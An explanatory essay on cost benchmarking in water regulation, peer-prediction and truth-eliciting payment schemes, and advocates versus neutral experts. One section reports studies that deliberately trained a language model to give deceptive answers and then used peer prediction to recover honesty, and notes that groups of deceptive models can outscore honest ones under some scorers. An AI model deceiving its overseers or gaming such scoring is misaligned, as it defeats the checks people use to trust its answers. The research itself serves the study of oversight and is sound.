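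- the lie of the land, measured by the number of pumping stations per kilometre of pipe
- how much treatment its water needs

Ofwat then ranked the companies by how their actual costs compared with the costs the models predicted. It took the fourth most efficient company as the benchmark for water and the third most efficient for sewage. It assumed that the others could become as efficient. If the benchmark company had spent, say, 96% of its predicted cost, every company would have had to manage on 96% of its own predicted cost.

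Ofwat's choice of the fourth company as the benchmark was a matter of judgment, and it cut the companies' allowances by about £1.2 billion. If Ofwat had moved the benchmark one place down the ranking in both services, the cut would have been about £450 million, a difference of £750 million. It is sensible to avoid the very top of the ranking, where a company may owe its position to luck or to some advantage that the models miss, but the statistics don't establish that fourth place is a better benchmark than fifth.

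This method falls between the rules in the theory. Each company's own spending goes into the models that predict its costs, as it would under a rule based on the average of all companies' costs. The benchmark company has more influence over its own allowance than the others have over theirs, as the lowest-cost company does under a best-practice yardstick. These effects are probably modest with this many companies. Ofwat also fixes the allowances for five years at a time, so a company benefits from a saving long before it shows up in the next benchmark. Companies share any overspending or underspending with their customers. In 2019, Ofwat offered better sharing terms to companies that submitted relatively efficient plans, to encourage them to reveal what they expected to spend.

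The pumping stations show how hard it is to find a good measure. Their number is a proxy for hilly terrain, but companies choose how many to build. Ofwat defends its models by saying that the industry helped develop them and that the CMA left them largely unchanged when it reviewed them after the 2019 decisions. It has considered other approaches, such as using engineering estimates to work out an efficient cost, and says nobody has yet identified one that is clearly better.

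The sums at stake have since grown, reaching £104 billion over five years in the 2024 review, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Every choice of variable moves money from some companies to others, and each company can pay consultants to argue for the choice that suits it.

### Neglected quality

A company can also lower its costs by providing worse service. Armstrong and Sappington point out that under a price cap, a company pays the whole cost of improving its service but can't charge customers what the improvement is worth to them. It will therefore provide too little quality unless the regulator rewards quality separately. A yardstick can spread this problem from one company to another. If A skimps on repairs, its costs fall, B's allowance falls with them, and B comes under pressure to skimp too.

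Ofwat also uses comparisons between companies to set some quality targets. In 2019 it gave the companies 15 common performance commitments, many with rewards and penalties. In three areas (interruptions to supply, sewage flooding inside homes, and pollution incidents), it set the target at the level it expected the best quarter of companies to reach.

This works reasonably well for failures that happen soon and can be counted. A pipe that is wearing out but won't burst for another fifteen years doesn't appear in any of these figures, so a company that neglects it looks the same as an efficient one. The Independent Water Commission, Jon Cunliffe's review of the industry, warned in July 2025 that low maintenance spending in the past may have kept later allowances too low.

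The Commission also identified two incentives to neglect maintenance. Since 2014, Ofwat had given companies a combined allowance for running costs and investment, so that they could choose the cheapest approach. A company that put off replacing its pipes could count the unspent money as an efficiency saving and spend it elsewhere or pay it out as dividends. Ofwat also graded companies' business plans and rewarded those that came close to its own expectations. A company that needed more money for maintenance than the benchmark figure therefore had a reason not to ask for it. The Commission called the difference an "invisible gap".

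Regulators compare companies to learn what the companies know. If the Commission is right, the grading undermined the comparison it was supposed to support, by rewarding companies for repeating what the regulator already believed.

More targets would not necessarily help. The Commission found that Ofwat's growing use of performance incentives had made investors' returns uncertain and may have held companies back. It recommended fewer targets, the same for every company, and separate maintenance allowances that companies can't spend on anything else.

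### Losing a comparator

In June 2021 Pennon, which owns South West Water, bought Bristol Water. The two water companies served different regions and had never competed for customers, so an ordinary merger inquiry would have had little to investigate. *Water mergers*, by the consultancy Oxera, explains that mergers in such industries are a concern because the regulator loses a comparator. The CMA (2022) therefore asked whether the merger removed an independent comparator and how that would affect Ofwat's work.

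In an earlier inquiry into a Pennon merger, the CMA distinguished two ways a merger can damage a benchmark. The benchmarking effect is that the standard for every other company becomes easier if an efficient company is absorbed by a less efficient one. The precision effect is that the regulator has less data for estimating its models when there are fewer companies.

The precision effect can be much larger than the loss of one company suggests. Suppose five equal-sized companies have population densities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the regulator wants to estimate how density affects cost. The variance of its estimate is

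σ² / Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)²

where σ² is the variance of costs that density doesn't explain, x<sub>i</sub> is each company's density and x̄ is the average density. With all five companies, the sum on the bottom is 10. If the first and last companies merge and report as one, the densities become 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the sum falls to 2. The regulator has lost one company in five and four fifths of its information about density.

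South West Water and Bristol Water differ markedly in scale and density, and Ofwat feared that merging their figures would hide much of what made each set informative. Companies in unusually sparse or crowded regions would then receive allowances that were too high or too low, even though their efficiency had not changed.

Pennon, advised by Oxera, argued that the merger would help customers because it would reduce the industry's total allowance. Ofwat replied that a lower total is no benefit if it comes from a less accurate model. Companies that receive too little may fail to maintain their networks, and customers of companies that receive too much will overpay. Ofwat also objected to a forecasting method that treated companies' future performance as random. Under that method, removing almost any company that did worse than expected would count as a gain, which can't be right as a general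 rule.

Ofwat's argument is stronger in principle, although Ofwat was also defending its own models. It is harder to judge how much the merger would have cost, because Ofwat blacked out most of the estimates in the version it published. Pennon's promised savings were uncertain too. Pennon had drawn on its experience with Bournemouth Water, an efficient company about a third of Bristol's size.

Ofwat thought firm commitments from Pennon might solve the problem. Bristol Water remained useful as a separate comparator after the takeover. In 2025, four years later, Ofwat cited Bristol Water's low leakage against Anglian. Separate figures preserve the variation in density that the models need, but the two companies are no longer fully independent, because the same owner decides how both are run and has an interest in both sets of results.

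### Plans for a regulator that relies less on benchmarks

Water companies told the Independent Water Commission that Ofwat's reliance on models had made its approach too theoretical, and that weaker performers couldn't get enough money to improve. Companies could be expected to say this whether or not it was true, but the Commission agreed that Ofwat had given too little weight to individual companies' circumstances. It still considered industry-wide benchmarks necessary to protect customers from monopoly power and encourage efficiency.

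The Commission's main proposal was a "supervisory approach", similar to how regulators oversee banks. Teams that include engineers and financial specialists would get to know each company, look out for problems early and use their judgment to balance the models' results. The Commission also wanted a new method for assessing the condition of pipes and treatment works. In England, a single regulator would take over Ofwat's work, drinking water inspection and the water functions of two environmental agencies. Companies that dispute its decisions would use a standard appeal, whereas the CMA currently has to remake the whole decision.

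Inspections could provide the evidence about worn-out assets that comparisons can't, and show whether a company's hills are as steep as it claims. But the inspectors will depend on a good relationship with the company they oversee and may come to see things its way, which economists call regulatory capture. A formula based on the costs of many companies is much harder for any one of them to influence, which is a large part of its appeal.

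Members of Parliament on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee raise the same worry in *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026). They ask for checks on the new regulator's powers and for measures to prevent a "revolving door" between its staff and the companies. The Commission had already recommended strong restrictions on staff who move between the two. The committee wants the new framework in place by 2030, but when it reported in November 2026, the government had not yet introduced the necessary bill.

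## Checking experts' reports against each other

Ofwat can compare companies' costs because it sees what they spend. Many principals see only what experts report, such as a company's forecast or a referee's opinion of a manuscript. They can still use payments to get honest reports, even if they never learn the truth, as long as each expert's private information helps predict what the others know.

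### A bet on the neighbour's report

Suppose water companies A and B are each equally likely to have low or high costs, and each knows only its own costs. Because their regions are similar, their costs match with probability 0.8. The regulator attaches a bet to A's cost report. A receives 1 if B reports the same cost level and pays 4 if B reports the opposite.

If B is honest, an honest A wins the bet 80% of the time and earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average. If A has low costs but claims high ones, it wins only 20% of the time and earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3 on average. A also earns −3 on average if it has high costs but claims low ones.

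With a bet like this, the regulator no longer has to pay an information rent, which was £20 million in the earlier example with a single company. If each point in the bet is worth £6.7 million, lying costs A slightly more than the £20 million A would gain from it, so A tells the truth without being paid a rent.

The bet still works when the companies have less in common, but the stakes have to rise. If their costs match with probability 0.55, a bet of +1 and −1.22 breaks even for an honest company, and a lie loses only 0.22. To make the lie cost 3 again, the regulator has to multiply the stakes by about 13.5. In general, if the match probability is q and a lie is worth G, the honest company must stand to

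win G(1 − q) / (2q − 1) or lose Gq / (2q − 1)

Both amounts grow without limit as q falls towards one half, but there is a bet that works for any q above it.

Crémer and McLean proved a general version of this for auctions, first in 1985 and then more fully in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988). Bidders normally keep a rent because the seller doesn't know how much they would pay. If the bidders know something about each other that the seller doesn't, the seller can design an auction that earns as much on average as if they knew the most each bidder would pay. According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), even an arbitrarily small correlation between bidders' private information is typically enough.

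The main condition is that no type of expert holds beliefs that are an average of other types' beliefs. Suppose low-cost companies think their neighbour has an 80% chance of reporting low costs, high-cost companies think the chance is 20%, and medium-cost companies think it is 50%, which is halfway between the two. Any bet on the neighbour's report that breaks even on average for a medium-cost company will break even or make a profit for at least one of the other two types, so the bet can't deter both from posing as medium-cost.

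### Why experts keep their rents

*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) calls the theorem a puzzle, because it suggests that private information is often worth nothing to the people who hold it. The bets needed to deter a £20 million lie show what goes wrong in practice:

| | Match probability 0.8 | Match probability 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest company wins | £6.7 million | £90 million |
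| Honest company loses | £26.7 million | £110 million |
| Standard deviation of the result | £13 million | £99 million |
| Effect of misjudging the probability by one percentage point | £0.3 million | £2 million |

With the weaker correlation, an honest company loses £110 million 45% of the time. If it has only £50 million to lose, the largest fair bet it can take makes lying cost it about £9 million, and the regulator must leave it the other £11 million as rent. Economists call this problem limited liability. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, credits Jacques Robert with showing that the theorem fails under either limited liability or risk aversion.

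A company that dislikes risk will want compensation for taking the bet. If the compensation rises in proportion to the variance, it will be about 56 times as large with the weaker correlation. The regulator can then easily spend more on compensation than it saves in rents.

The regulator must also know how the company judges its chances. If A thinks the match probability is 0.50 when the regulator has assumed 0.55, A expects to lose £10 million by being honest and may refuse to take part. If A thinks it is 0.60, A expects a rent of £10 million. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) reports that critics blame the theorem's strange conclusion partly on the assumption that the seller and the bidders all know the exact probabilities. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* finds that a principal who needs a scheme to work for a range of possible beliefs may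 have to leave some rent and use a simpler scheme.

Bets also fail if two companies with different costs hold the same beliefs about their neighbour. Imagine that A's costs are high only because of a faulty treatment works that nobody else knows about. A will expect the same report from B as a low-cost company would, so every bet on that report is worth the same to both. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that whether full extraction is the normal case or a rare one depends on how far theorists allow for situations like this. (Collusion is another reason for failure, which Laffont and Martimort analysed in 2000.)

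### Peer prediction

The same idea is more practical when the principal only wants honest opinions and has no large rents to recover. People who review products or grant proposals often have little to gain by lying, but also no reason to put in much effort. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction, a method that pays each reviewer according to how well her report predicts another reviewer's.

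In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. People like a good one 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time. A rater who disliked the product should conclude that it is probably poor, but that the next rater still has a 54% chance of liking it. If a website paid her for agreeing with the next rater, she would earn more on average by saying she liked it.

Under peer prediction, the website takes her rating and works out how likely it makes each possible rating from a second person, the reference rater. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that this calculation gave to the reference rater's actual rating:

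| Her report | Reference rater liked it | Reference rater disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| Disliked it | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.77 |

If she disliked the product, she expects a score of −0.69 for admitting it and about −0.75 for claiming she liked it, because the false claim scores very badly whenever the reference rater disliked the product. Honesty is best for her as long as she expects the reference rater to be honest. The website can add a constant to make the payments positive, and multiply the scores to make effort worthwhile.

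The multiplier has to be large because the ratings are only weakly correlated. Trying the product raises a rater's expected score by 0.024 over guessing. If trying it costs her £1 in time and trouble, the website has to pay about £42 per point, and the gap between her best and worst payments is nearly £40. The regulator has the same problem on a larger scale with weakly correlated companies.

The website also needs to know the probabilities in the example. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings, but a rater may know more than the website. An economist on a grant panel might have a good idea of what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. She can then raise her score by shifting her report from her own opinion towards theirs.

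Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to manage without knowing the probabilities. Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The scoring rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. An answer's score is

ln (share of people who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric one. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

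Suppose a large crowd tries a poor product from the same example, so 55% dislike it. Those who liked it predict that 29% will dislike it, and those who disliked it predict 46%. The average prediction is about 37%, so saying "disliked it" earns ln (0.55 / 0.37), or about 0.4. A person who disliked the product thinks it is poor with probability 0.79. She expects to earn 0.15 by saying she disliked it and to lose 0.19 by claiming she liked it. Her own experience is evidence that dislike is more common than other people realise, so she expects to do better by answering honestly, even if she thinks she is in the minority.

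Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 schemes of this kind in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. He points out that Prelec's scheme needs many respondents and assumes they all started with the same beliefs, although data from similar surveys show that starting beliefs often differ widely.

### Empty answers

Raters can all score higher by always saying they liked the product. Each then scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest, and a rater who instead says she disliked it scores −0.62. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because people's answers don't depend on what they know. The principal learns nothing and pays more than if the raters were honest. Prelec's scheme has uninformative equilibria too.

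Miller and colleagues suggest taking each rater's payment out of another rater's, so that the raters can't gain as a group, and choosing the reference rater at random after the ratings are in. They also expect limits on communication and a preference for honesty to steer raters towards the truthful equilibrium.

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested that expectation online. Groups of three players imagined collecting sweets from one of two houses, one of which gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. Each player privately received M&M's or gummy bears, then reported one or the other to a clown. The clown paid the most, $1.50, when a player and the reference player both claimed M&M's. If everyone had been honest, each player would have earned $0.91 on average. Over twenty rounds, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%,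 and only 5% of games ended in honest reporting.

The players couldn't talk to each other, but they could coordinate by using a summary of earlier claims. When the researchers made agreeing on either sweet equally profitable, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common.

The researchers then tried to remove the temptation to settle on a single answer. They used groups of four, which let them base each player's pay on the reports of all the others. Each player earned $0.15 if everyone gave the same report, compared with an expected $0.50 for honesty. Almost no group settled on a single answer, but no group became honest either. When players instead received a flat $0.90 a round, with no comparison of reports, two-thirds told the truth in every round.

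This comparison favours flat pay, because players on it were alone and could tell the truth without effort, whereas a real reviewer has to read the manuscript. Even so, the experiment shows that people can learn from a payment rule to treat honest reporting as a strategic game, and that removing the most profitable lie doesn't necessarily make them stop.

### Asking many questions

Later schemes compare experts over many questions so that uninformative answers earn nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed one in 2013 for yes-or-no questions. It rewards two experts based on how often their answers match on the same item, minus how often they match on different items. Two raters who always say "liked it" match 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing. Honest raters in the product example match 62.5% of the time on the same product and 54.5% of the time on different ones, so they earn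 the difference.

Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea in 2016 to questions with more than two answers. Lehmann also describes schemes by Kong and Schoenebeck in which honesty is the equilibrium that pays experts the most. These schemes require each expert to answer more than twice as many questions as there are possible answers to each question.

These schemes only measure whether the experts' answers vary together. Two reviewers who both judge manuscripts by their length will also agree more often about the same manuscript than about different ones, so the payments reward shared mistakes as well as knowledge.

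### What tests on people have found

Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend these schemes for use in business or policy yet. Most tests of the Bayesian truth serum never explained it. The researchers told people that honest answers would maximise their score and asked them to trust this, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. (The claim isn't always true, since it depends on what the others do.)

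The method seems to make people more honest. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people how much of their earnings they would give to charity. People who had to pay gave 44%, while people answering a hypothetical question said 77%. The hypothetical figure fell to 47% when the researchers added the assurance about honest answers. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a smaller effect when students voted on donations to public goods. Support was 81% in a hypothetical vote, 66% with the assurance and 40% when the money was real. A principal could have given the same assurance without any scoring scheme behind it, so neither result is strong evidence about the scheme itself. Better evidence comes from another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, in which they gave no assurance and only showed people their scores. Over time, fewer people claimed to recognise names that the researchers had made up.

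Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) fully explained to participants how they would be paid. Participants had to work out which of two boxes was the "true" one, and could draw marbles from it by doing unpaid tasks. Those who bet on each other's answers did more of these tasks than people on flat pay, but fewer than people who bet on the truth. The extra effort made their answers more accurate. Players in Gao and colleagues' experiment did not have to make this kind of effort. Together, the two experiments suggest that comparing reports is more useful for getting people to find things out than for getting them to report what they already know.

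### Tests on language models

Language models remove one obstacle, since they can learn from a score without understanding how it works. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train them. Several models answer the same question. A separate scoring model, which can be much weaker, then estimates how likely model B's answer is before and after seeing model A's. Model A's score is

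log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

averaged over the other models. An informative answer should make the others easier to predict, including their mistakes, much as a student who solves a hard problem can often guess where classmates went wrong.

The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, without using any correct answers. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct judgments of the answers by a model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

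Weaker scoring models often worked better. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong scorer can work out the answer without help, so the other models' answers give it little new information, while a weak scorer depends on them. The scorer therefore has to be chosen carefully. In a separate test on smaller models, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter scorer and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter direct judge reached 0.24. The researchers recommend choosing the scorer by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so the principal must still be able to check some of the work.

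Their theorems cover the case where one model deceives and the others are honest. They also tested groups of four models with different numbers of deceivers. With a scorer of 7 billion parameters, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. A scorer about a twentieth of that size worked better. Each model still gained on average by being honest, whatever the others did, but when three of the four were deceptive, the scores no longer reliably separated honest models from deceptive ones.

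Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used a scheme based on one of Kong's. Three models of about 7 billion parameters judged whether a fourth model's answers were correct. For each pair of judges, the researchers counted how often both said yes, both said no, or they disagreed one way or the other. The payment used the determinant of these counts:

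(both yes × both no) − (only the first yes × only the second yes)

If either judge answers yes every time, both products are zero and the pair earns nothing. The researchers calculated this for each half of the questions and multiplied the two results. They then adjusted each judge's answers over ten rounds to raise its payment.

On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the judges' majority vote was 71% accurate, against 60% for the best method it was compared with. The two weaker judges improved from 42% and 46% to about 69%, and the strongest from 63% to 68%. All three ended above the strongest judge's starting score, so the weaker ones hadn't simply copied it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote was only 23% accurate, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

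Chen and colleagues' proof that honesty is rewarded assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. They consider this natural because the models run separately. But one of the three judges was the same model that had written the answers, and another came from the same family, so running them separately does little to prevent shared mistakes.

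## Why a decision-maker may prefer biased advocates to a neutral expert

Peer prediction and bets on a neighbour's report are designed to make each expert honest. Courts and many governments rely instead on advocates, experts who are rewarded when one side succeeds, whatever the truth. Nobody expects a barrister to volunteer the weak points in a client's case, or a transport ministry to argue for spending less on roads. Economists have found reasons to hire advocates even when a neutral expert is available, and have identified some conditions in which this goes wrong.

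### Paying one person to look for both sides

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, start from the fact that someone has to find the evidence. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to raise, cut or keep its allowance for replacing water pipes. Evidence that pipes wear out faster than the regulator thought would justify raising it, and evidence of a cheaper way to replace them would justify cutting it. If both are found, they offset each other and the regulator should leave the allowance unchanged, as it should if neither is found.

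Suppose each kind of evidence has a 50% chance of existing, independently of the other. Searching for one kind costs an investigator £10,000 in time and effort. If the evidence exists, the search finds it 80% of the time, so 40% of searches succeed.

The regulator can't see how hard anyone searches. It can judge the evidence it is shown, but it can't write an enforceable contract that pays for good evidence, because a court couldn't settle a dispute about its quality. Pay therefore has to depend on the decision, which everyone can see. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model in this form, with risk-neutral experts whom the principal can't fine.

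Suppose the regulator hires one neutral investigator and pays a bonus whenever the findings lead it to change the allowance, in either direction. An investigator who looks for only one kind of evidence earns the bonus 40% of the time. Looking for the other kind as well adds 24 percentage points, from cases where only the second search succeeds, but removes 16 points, from cases where both succeed and the findings cancel out. The second search therefore raises the chance of a bonus by only 8 points, so the bonus has to be £125,000 for that search to add £10,000 to the investigator's expected pay.

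Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates. One looks for evidence for raising the allowance and earns a bonus only if the regulator raises it. The other looks for evidence for cutting it and earns a bonus only if the regulator cuts it. Each wins if her own search succeeds and her opponent's fails, which happens 24% of the time. She never wins without searching, so a bonus of £41,667 is enough to make her search.

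| | One neutral investigator | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, where x is the chance of success and K the cost of a search | K / [x(1 − 2x)] = £125,000 | K / [x(1 − x)] = £41,667 |
| Expected payment | £60,000 | £20,000 |
| Cost of both searches | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Rent | £40,000 | none |

If searches succeed half the time or more, no bonus will persuade the neutral investigator to look for both kinds of evidence, because the second search makes him lose a bonus at least as often as it earns him one. Paying him for leaving the allowance alone doesn't help either, since he could earn that money by doing nothing. The problem is worse if he can finish one search before starting the other, because he will stop looking once he has found something.

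Luck in one advocate's search is independent of luck in the other's, so by Holmström's reasoning the regulator learns nothing from comparing their results. The regulator gains from dividing the job because its two halves interfere with each other when one person does both.

*Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that reward good information directly, which real employers can sometimes offer. It still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially when each partisan argues one side, presumably because partisans already want a particular decision and need less money to pursue it.

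Advocates become more expensive when evidence arrives gradually. If each advocate in the example can search again after a failed first search, the second search succeeds only 13% of the time, because the first failure suggests there is nothing to find. If her opponent has already found something, the best she can achieve is for the regulator to leave the allowance unchanged. By the formulas of Beniers and colleagues, the regulator must then pay her £75,000 for that outcome and £150,000 for a win, which leaves each advocate an expected rent of £59,000.

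The regulator could let the advocates search in turn and set the second advocate's bonus after seeing what the first has found. If each advocate searches only once, the regulator pays no rent. Budgeting in most European countries roughly follows this order, with spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. However, searching in turn either delays the decision or gives each side less time to search.

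### What advocates hide

So far nobody in the example could conceal a finding. If they can, the advocate for a higher allowance will keep quiet when she comes across the cheaper method. Her opponent will miss it 20% of the time, and the regulator may then raise an allowance that it should have left unchanged.

A neutral investigator has the same temptation if his pay depends on the decision. If he finds both kinds of evidence, he can hide one and collect £125,000. A fixed salary would remove his reason to hide evidence, but also his reason to search for it.

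Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, find a similar trade-off when nobody receives a bonus. Their adviser wants the same thing as the decision-maker but has a different opinion. Suppose a regulator thinks the pipes need £100 million and an engineer thinks they need £120 million. A survey would be about as reliable as what each already believes, so each would move halfway towards its result. The engineer expects the survey to come out near £120 million and bring the regulator up to £110 million, so he has a reason to carry it out. He also knows that if he presents no result, the regulator will suspect him of hiding a low one and allow less than £100 million. An engineer who agreed with the regulator would have neither motive.

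But the survey only halves the disagreement, so the engineer will hide some of the results that count against him. Che and Kartik conclude that the decision-maker should still choose an adviser who disagrees at least a little. When the disagreement is small, the adviser hides a negligible amount of information, but his extra effort is still valuable. This argument applies to advisers who expect the evidence to prove them right. An adviser who merely wants a bigger budget doesn't expect a survey to help, and the model gives no clear reason to prefer such an adviser.

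### Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

If advocates hide what hurts them, the decision-maker has to rely on each to reveal what the other hides. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed when this works. They assume evidence is verifiable, meaning a party can withhold it but not forge it.

Suppose the allowance stands at £100 million and four facts bear on it. Two would add £8 million and £5 million, and the others would take off £6 million and £3 million, so a fully informed regulator would allow £104 million. A naive regulator counts only the facts it is shown. If it hears only from the water company, it sees the first two facts and allows £113 million. If a customers' group can produce the other two, it allows £104 million, even though it never considers what either side might be hiding.

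Two advocates with opposed interests can lead a naive judge to the right figure, whatever the facts, as long as both advocates know them. If the judge is about to settle on the wrong figure, one side would prefer the right one and can get it by revealing everything it knows.

A sophisticated judge may not need a second, opposing advocate. Suppose an inspector has graded a company's pipes from 1 (as new) to 5 (failing), and the company can show the certificate or withhold it. The regulator announces that it will treat a withheld certificate as grade 1. A company with pipes graded 2 to 5 will then show its certificate to get more money. Only a company with grade 1 pipes gains nothing by showing it, so the regulator learns the grade in every case. To do this, the regulator has to know that the certificate exists and what the company wants it to believe. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition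 can replace this knowledge and scepticism if the parties' interests are opposed enough. In other settings the judge needs both competition and scepticism.

Their result for naive judges depends on several assumptions, and some are safer than others.

The judge may be naive about the parties' motives but has to understand the evidence. A regulator that can't tell a £6 million fact from a £3 million one will get the wrong answer however much evidence it sees. The evidence also has to be hard to forge, which is a reasonable assumption for pipe inspections but less so for forecasts. Finally, the parties' interests must conflict. If the second party is a union of pipe-layers, it will be as reluctant as the company to mention the cheaper method, and the regulator will stay at £113 million.

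Equal access to evidence is the assumption most likely to fail in regulation, because the company owns the pipes and keeps the records. If the customers' group never hears about the cheaper method, it can't tell the regulator, and the naive regulator allows £110 million. Scepticism only partly solves this. A regulator that doesn't know whether the company has a certificate can't treat silence as an admission, because some companies are silent because they have no certificate to show.

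Che and Severinov (2017), in *Disclosure and Legal Advice*, study a dispute in which either party, both or neither may hold the evidence, and the judge doesn't know which. The parties then typically don't disclose everything. A lawyer can tell a client which evidence the judge will find favourable, and confidentiality rules help the client hide the rest. Che and Severinov find that legal advice doesn't change the ruling if it is free and lawyers reveal everything that helps their clients. This is because people without lawyers reveal or withhold the wrong evidence only when the judge would have ruled the same way anyway.

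Advice does matter when a lawyer is known for leaving out helpful evidence that the case doesn't need. The judge then infers less from that lawyer's silence, so hiding harmful evidence becomes safer and decisions get worse. Decisions improve when advice is expensive, because people with nothing to show will pay for a lawyer to avoid looking as though they have something to hide, while people with mildly harmful evidence would rather reveal it than pay.

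### When neither side can prove its case

Under inquisitorial procedure, the judge investigates in person instead of relying on the parties to present the evidence, as in adversarial procedure. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) finds that adversarial procedure is strictly better even when the investigating judge is on average as well informed as the parties, because the judge in an adversarial procedure can choose which party bears the burden of proof.

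In a simplified example, a company makes a claim that is as likely to be true as false. An investigating judge discovers the truth 60% of the time and otherwise has to guess, so the judge is wrong in 20% of cases. Under adversarial procedure, suppose the company can prove a true claim 90% of the time and its opponent can disprove a false one 30% of the time, which also averages 60%. If neither side proves anything, the claim is probably false, because the company could usually have proved a true one. A judge who then rules against the company is wrong only when the claim is true and the company lacks proof, which happens in 5% of cases.

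If both sides could prove their case 60% of the time, the judge would learn nothing when neither succeeded and would be wrong 20% of the time, just like the investigator. Making one party better informed helps in two ways, because that party proves its case more often and the judge can infer more from its silence. Shin describes this as increasing returns to a party's information, which an investigating judge doesn't get. The judge does need some idea of which party is better placed to know, but that is easy enough in a dispute over the state of a company's pipes.

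In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compare opposing parties with a neutral investigator. In their model, each party shows the judge only its most favourable piece of evidence, while the investigator takes the average of everything found. They conclude that neither procedure is always better.

Whether biased advocates or a neutral expert give the more accurate answer can depend on how the evidence is spread. Suppose a company and a customers' group each collect ten independent estimates of a cost. The company shows the judge its highest, the customers' group shows its lowest, and the judge takes the midpoint. A neutral expert would average all twenty. If the estimates are spread evenly between two fixed limits, the highest and lowest indicate those limits well, and the midpoint has about a sixth less variance than the average. If the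 estimates follow a bell curve, the extreme values depend mostly on chance, and the midpoint has more than three times the variance of the average. A judge who relies on advocates should therefore worry most about questions on which a determined party can always find someone with an outlandish opinion.

### Advice that nobody can verify

An engineer's opinion about how much money a network needs may come with no proof. Economists call such advice cheap talk, and Crawford and Sobel published the standard model of it in 1982. Suppose the right amount is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £100 million, and the engineer always wants £10 million more than that. If the regulator believed his figures, the engineer would add £10 million to all of them. The regulator can learn at most whether the right amount is above or below £30 million, and will then allow £65 million if it is above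 and £15 million if it is below. When the right amount is £30 million, the engineer wants £40 million, which is equally far from both allowances. He prefers the larger allowance if the right amount is higher and the smaller one if it is lower, so he has no reason to mislead the regulator about which it is.

The regulator's typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is about £18 million, so the regulator would do better to let the engineer decide and accept being £10 million too generous.

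In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan let the decision-maker consult a second expert after the first. If both are biased in the same direction, hearing both is never better than hearing one. For example, an engineer who wants too much money has little reason to correct the exaggeration of a colleague who wants the same. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, it always helps to hear both. One round of advice never reveals everything, but a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal may bring out the whole truth.

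When experts report at the same time, a cruder method is for the regulator to ask both for the exact figure and threaten that, if their answers differ, it will choose something both would hate. *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) points out that this relies on honest experts always agreeing exactly. If each sees the truth with even a slight error, their honest reports will differ, and the regulator will have to carry out its threat against honest experts.

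Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found a better method for questions with several dimensions. The decision-maker asks each expert about something that expert has no reason to lie about. Suppose the regulator must choose one sum for pipes and another for treatment works, and the right figures are £60 million and £40 million. The company wants £10 million more than the right figure for each. A pipe manufacturer wants £10 million more for pipes but the right figure for treatment.

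The regulator can get both figures right by asking the manufacturer for the total and the company how much of it should go to pipes. If the company exaggerates the figure for pipes, the extra money comes out of treatment, where it also wants more. It gains nothing by exaggerating, so it gives the true figure of £60 million. If the manufacturer exaggerates the total, the extra goes to treatment, where the manufacturer doesn't want more, so it gives the true total of £100 million.

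The method would work just as well if each expert wanted £1 billion too much, because it depends on the directions of the experts' biases. It fails only if these lie along the same line. For example, if both experts wanted too much for pipes and nothing else, neither would give an honest figure for pipes.

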